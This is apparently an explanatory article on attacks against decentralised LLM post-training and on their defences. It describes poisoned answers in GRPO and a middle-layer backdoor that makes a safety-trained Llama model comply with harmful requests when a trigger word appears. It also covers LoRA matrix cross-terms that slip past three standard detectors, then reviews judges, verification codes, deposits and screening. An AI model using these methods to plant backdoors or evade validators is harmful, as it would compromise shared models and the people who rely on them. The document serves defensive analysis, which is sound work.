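Better models are harder to poison because a poisoned answer has a smaller advantage when more of the honest answers are right. Suppose three of the 12 answers to a question are poisoned but correct. If all nine honest answers are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If six of the honest answers are right, this falls to 0.58. If all nine are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

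The attacker wrote a quarter of all the answers, a large share, and had access to correct solutions. The attack worked about as well in two further tests without these solutions, where the attacker generated several answers to each question and assumed that the most common result was correct.

The attack's success also depended on who chose the questions. When everyone answered the same questions, the attack failed if the attacker's share was very small. When participants chose their own, the attacker could write the whole group of answers to a question, and the attack remained strong even at small shares.

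In centralised GRPO, the model writes all the answers itself, so an attacker can poison only the questions or the reference solutions. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they considered it robust to poisoned preference data in that setting. If outsiders write the answers, an attacker can also poison those directly, which centralised training doesn't allow.

### A backdoor in the middle layers

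A participant who holds only middle layers doesn't directly see the model's input or output text. An earlier attack on layer-split training flipped the signs of activations, which damaged the whole model and would be easy to notice. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant in the middle can also plant a backdoor.

Researchers divided Llama-3.2 1B, a small public model that had already been through safety training, into four groups of four layers. An attacker controlled the second group. Before the shared training began, the attacker used a private copy of the model to find a change to those four layers that would make the model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger word. Then, while the participants fine-tuned the shared model on conversations about finance, the attacker added this change a tenth at a time.

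The finished model responded safely to about 80% of harmful requests without the trigger, but to only 6% with it. Its performance on the finance conversations hardly changed. Ersoy and colleagues then trained the model on examples of safe responses, but the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. The same safety training removed the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start.

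Clean preference training nearly eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoors. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of later training, so they don't show that layer-split backdoors last longer.

The attacker has to know the original model and which layers they will control, although they could prepare a change for every possible group of layers. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, nobody else held a copy of the attacker's layers.

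Pluralis-8B would have been a harder target. It started from random parameters, so there was no public model to practise on. About 15 machines also held copies of each middle group and regularly averaged their parameters. Averaging would have removed most of one machine's change unless the attacker scaled it up, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement. The attack is more realistic when strangers fine-tune a public model together. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defences.

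### Harmless-looking parts of a harmful update

Participants can send much less data if they fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation, known as LoRA. They leave the original parameters $W$ unchanged and train two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the update:

$$W' = W + AB$$

In one common federated design, the server averages everyone's $A$ matrices and $B$ matrices separately, then multiplies the results. With $n$ participants, this gives

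$$\bar{A}\bar{B} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_i B_j$$

The sum includes the products of each participant's $A$ and every other participant's $B$, which nobody submitted. A server that checks the matrices one at a time never examines these products.

Suppose $A$ is the row $(1, -1)$ and $B$ is the column $(2, 1)$. Their product is $1 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 = 1$. Swapping the two numbers in $B$ keeps its size the same but changes the product to −1, which reverses the update's direction.

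*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on such systems with ten participants, two of them malicious. The attackers prepared a harmful pair of matrices in advance. In each round, they moved the shared matrices a little closer to that pair while keeping their own submissions within the normal variation between participants. Three standard detectors caught at most 1.2% of the malicious submissions. On a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, the attack reached its target in 42 rounds, compared with 82 for poisoning the training data.

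The attack did modest damage, raising openly malicious content from 1.4% to 6.6% of answers for LLaMA-7B and from 0.3% to 5.6% for ChatGLM-6B. The paper's results for LLaMA-13B conflict. Its introduction reports that overlap with reference answers fell from 0.83 to 0.71, but its results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83. The attackers moved $A$ and $B$ toward their targets separately, so it isn't clear how much of the harm came from the unchecked product and how much from many small shifts adding up.

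Dong and colleagues suggest checking the product too, but didn't test this. They warn that it would sacrifice some of LoRA's efficiency. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and outputs and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have about 164,000 entries, while their product has 26 million. The server can work out the product's size without calculating all of those entries, because

$$\lVert AB \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big[(A^\top A)(BB^\top)\big]$$

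where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a 16-by-16 matrix. Size alone isn't enough, though. The products 1 and −1 in the example are the same size, so the server would have to compare directions as well. Even then, it might accept small shifts like those in Baruch and colleagues' attack.

### Checking answers

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences against poisoned answers. The first runs each answer through the current model and rejects the answer if any token wasn't among the model's 50 most likely at that point. The second uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to check each answer for errors or irrelevant material.

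| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | With the probability check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Prevented | Prevented |
| Use of the attacker's code library | In over 50% of answers | Prevented | Prevented |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Not prevented | Worked until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not prevented | Not prevented |

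The probability check takes little compute, because a model can process a finished answer in a single pass, but it requires everyone to be training the same model. It probably missed the false sum because the model already gave "5" a reasonable chance of following "2 + 2 =". The judge can be used with different models, but it rejected about a quarter of the good honest solutions. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the good honest solutions, but also 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. The judge might have been less effective if any of the attackers had tried to fool it.

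Neither defence stopped the long answers, because they were correct and came from the model itself. The attacker had generated many answers and submitted the longest correct ones. A length limit would help, but could also cut off honest answers to hard questions.

INTELLECT-2 used a more elaborate check, in which each participant's machine records a short code every 32 tokens while generating an answer. The code is calculated from the model's internal values. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the codes. Recording the codes slows generation by about 1%, and validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation. The check catches participants who calculate the codes with an altered model or one that needs less compute.

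Checking that the correct model processed a text can't prove that the model wrote it, because an attacker could write an answer by hand and then run it through the model. Validators therefore also check whether the token probabilities look like those of normally generated text. A short error might still pass if the model assigns it a high probability. A formula assigns the questions so that participants can't choose ones that suit them.

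Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter method, which they didn't implement. If all machines did exactly the same arithmetic and used known random seeds, another participant could check that an answer was the one the model should have produced. If the project also assigned the seeds, attackers couldn't generate many answers and submit the longest. But different GPUs often round numbers slightly differently, so exact reproduction needs special software, which may slow the work.

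### Samples and deposits

Validators can save time by checking only a random sample of the work. Suppose they check 10% of batches and recognise every bad one they check. An attacker who keeps sending bad batches will get nine past them on average before they catch one.

INTELLECT-2 expels participants whose work fails a check and "slashes" them, which normally means confiscating a deposit. With a deposit of $100, the attacker in this example would pay about $11 for each bad batch that got through. That may deter people who want payment for work they haven't done, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor might consider it cheap, especially if they can rejoin under a new name. Larger deposits would deter attackers more, but would also keep out honest people who can't afford them.

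### Checking updates and machines

Recomputing an update takes much more computation than checking an answer. In Covenant-72B, recomputing one participant's update for a single round would have taken another eight GPUs about 20 minutes. The project instead measured how much an update reduced the model's loss on a small batch of text, and checked only some of the participants each round. It gave a negative score to participants whose updates reduced the loss more on random text than on their assigned text, since they might have copied someone else's work. It also scaled updates relative to their median size so that no single update could dominate the average.

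These checks are good at catching useless, copied or oversized updates, but they would probably miss a backdoor like Bagdasaryan and colleagues', which didn't make the model worse at its normal task.

Giving the same job to several machines and accepting the majority's result could catch a backdoor that a loss score misses. If 10% of machines are dishonest and work together, and three machines chosen at random do each job, the dishonest ones have a majority in about 2.8% of jobs. However, this triples the computation and requires honest machines to produce matching results. The copies of each layer group in Pluralis-8B diverged between averaging rounds, so their results would have differed slightly even if every machine was honest. An attacker could hide small changes among those differences.

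Pluralis-8B relied mainly on screening machines before they joined. The operator checked that each machine was powerful enough and was running unmodified software. It also issued credentials that expired quickly, so it could remove a participant by refusing to renew them. These checks took little computation compared with repeating the training, but they didn't verify each update. The averaging rule put no limit on the parameters a machine could send, and gave more weight to machines that reported processing more examples. Someone who got modified software past the entry check could have sent extreme values or overstated how many examples they had processed.

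The operator also assigned each machine its layers, which made it harder for an attacker to take over one group. Six machines would have made up over a third of a middle group if they had all been placed in it, but only about 6% to 13% of each if they had been spread evenly across the five middle groups.
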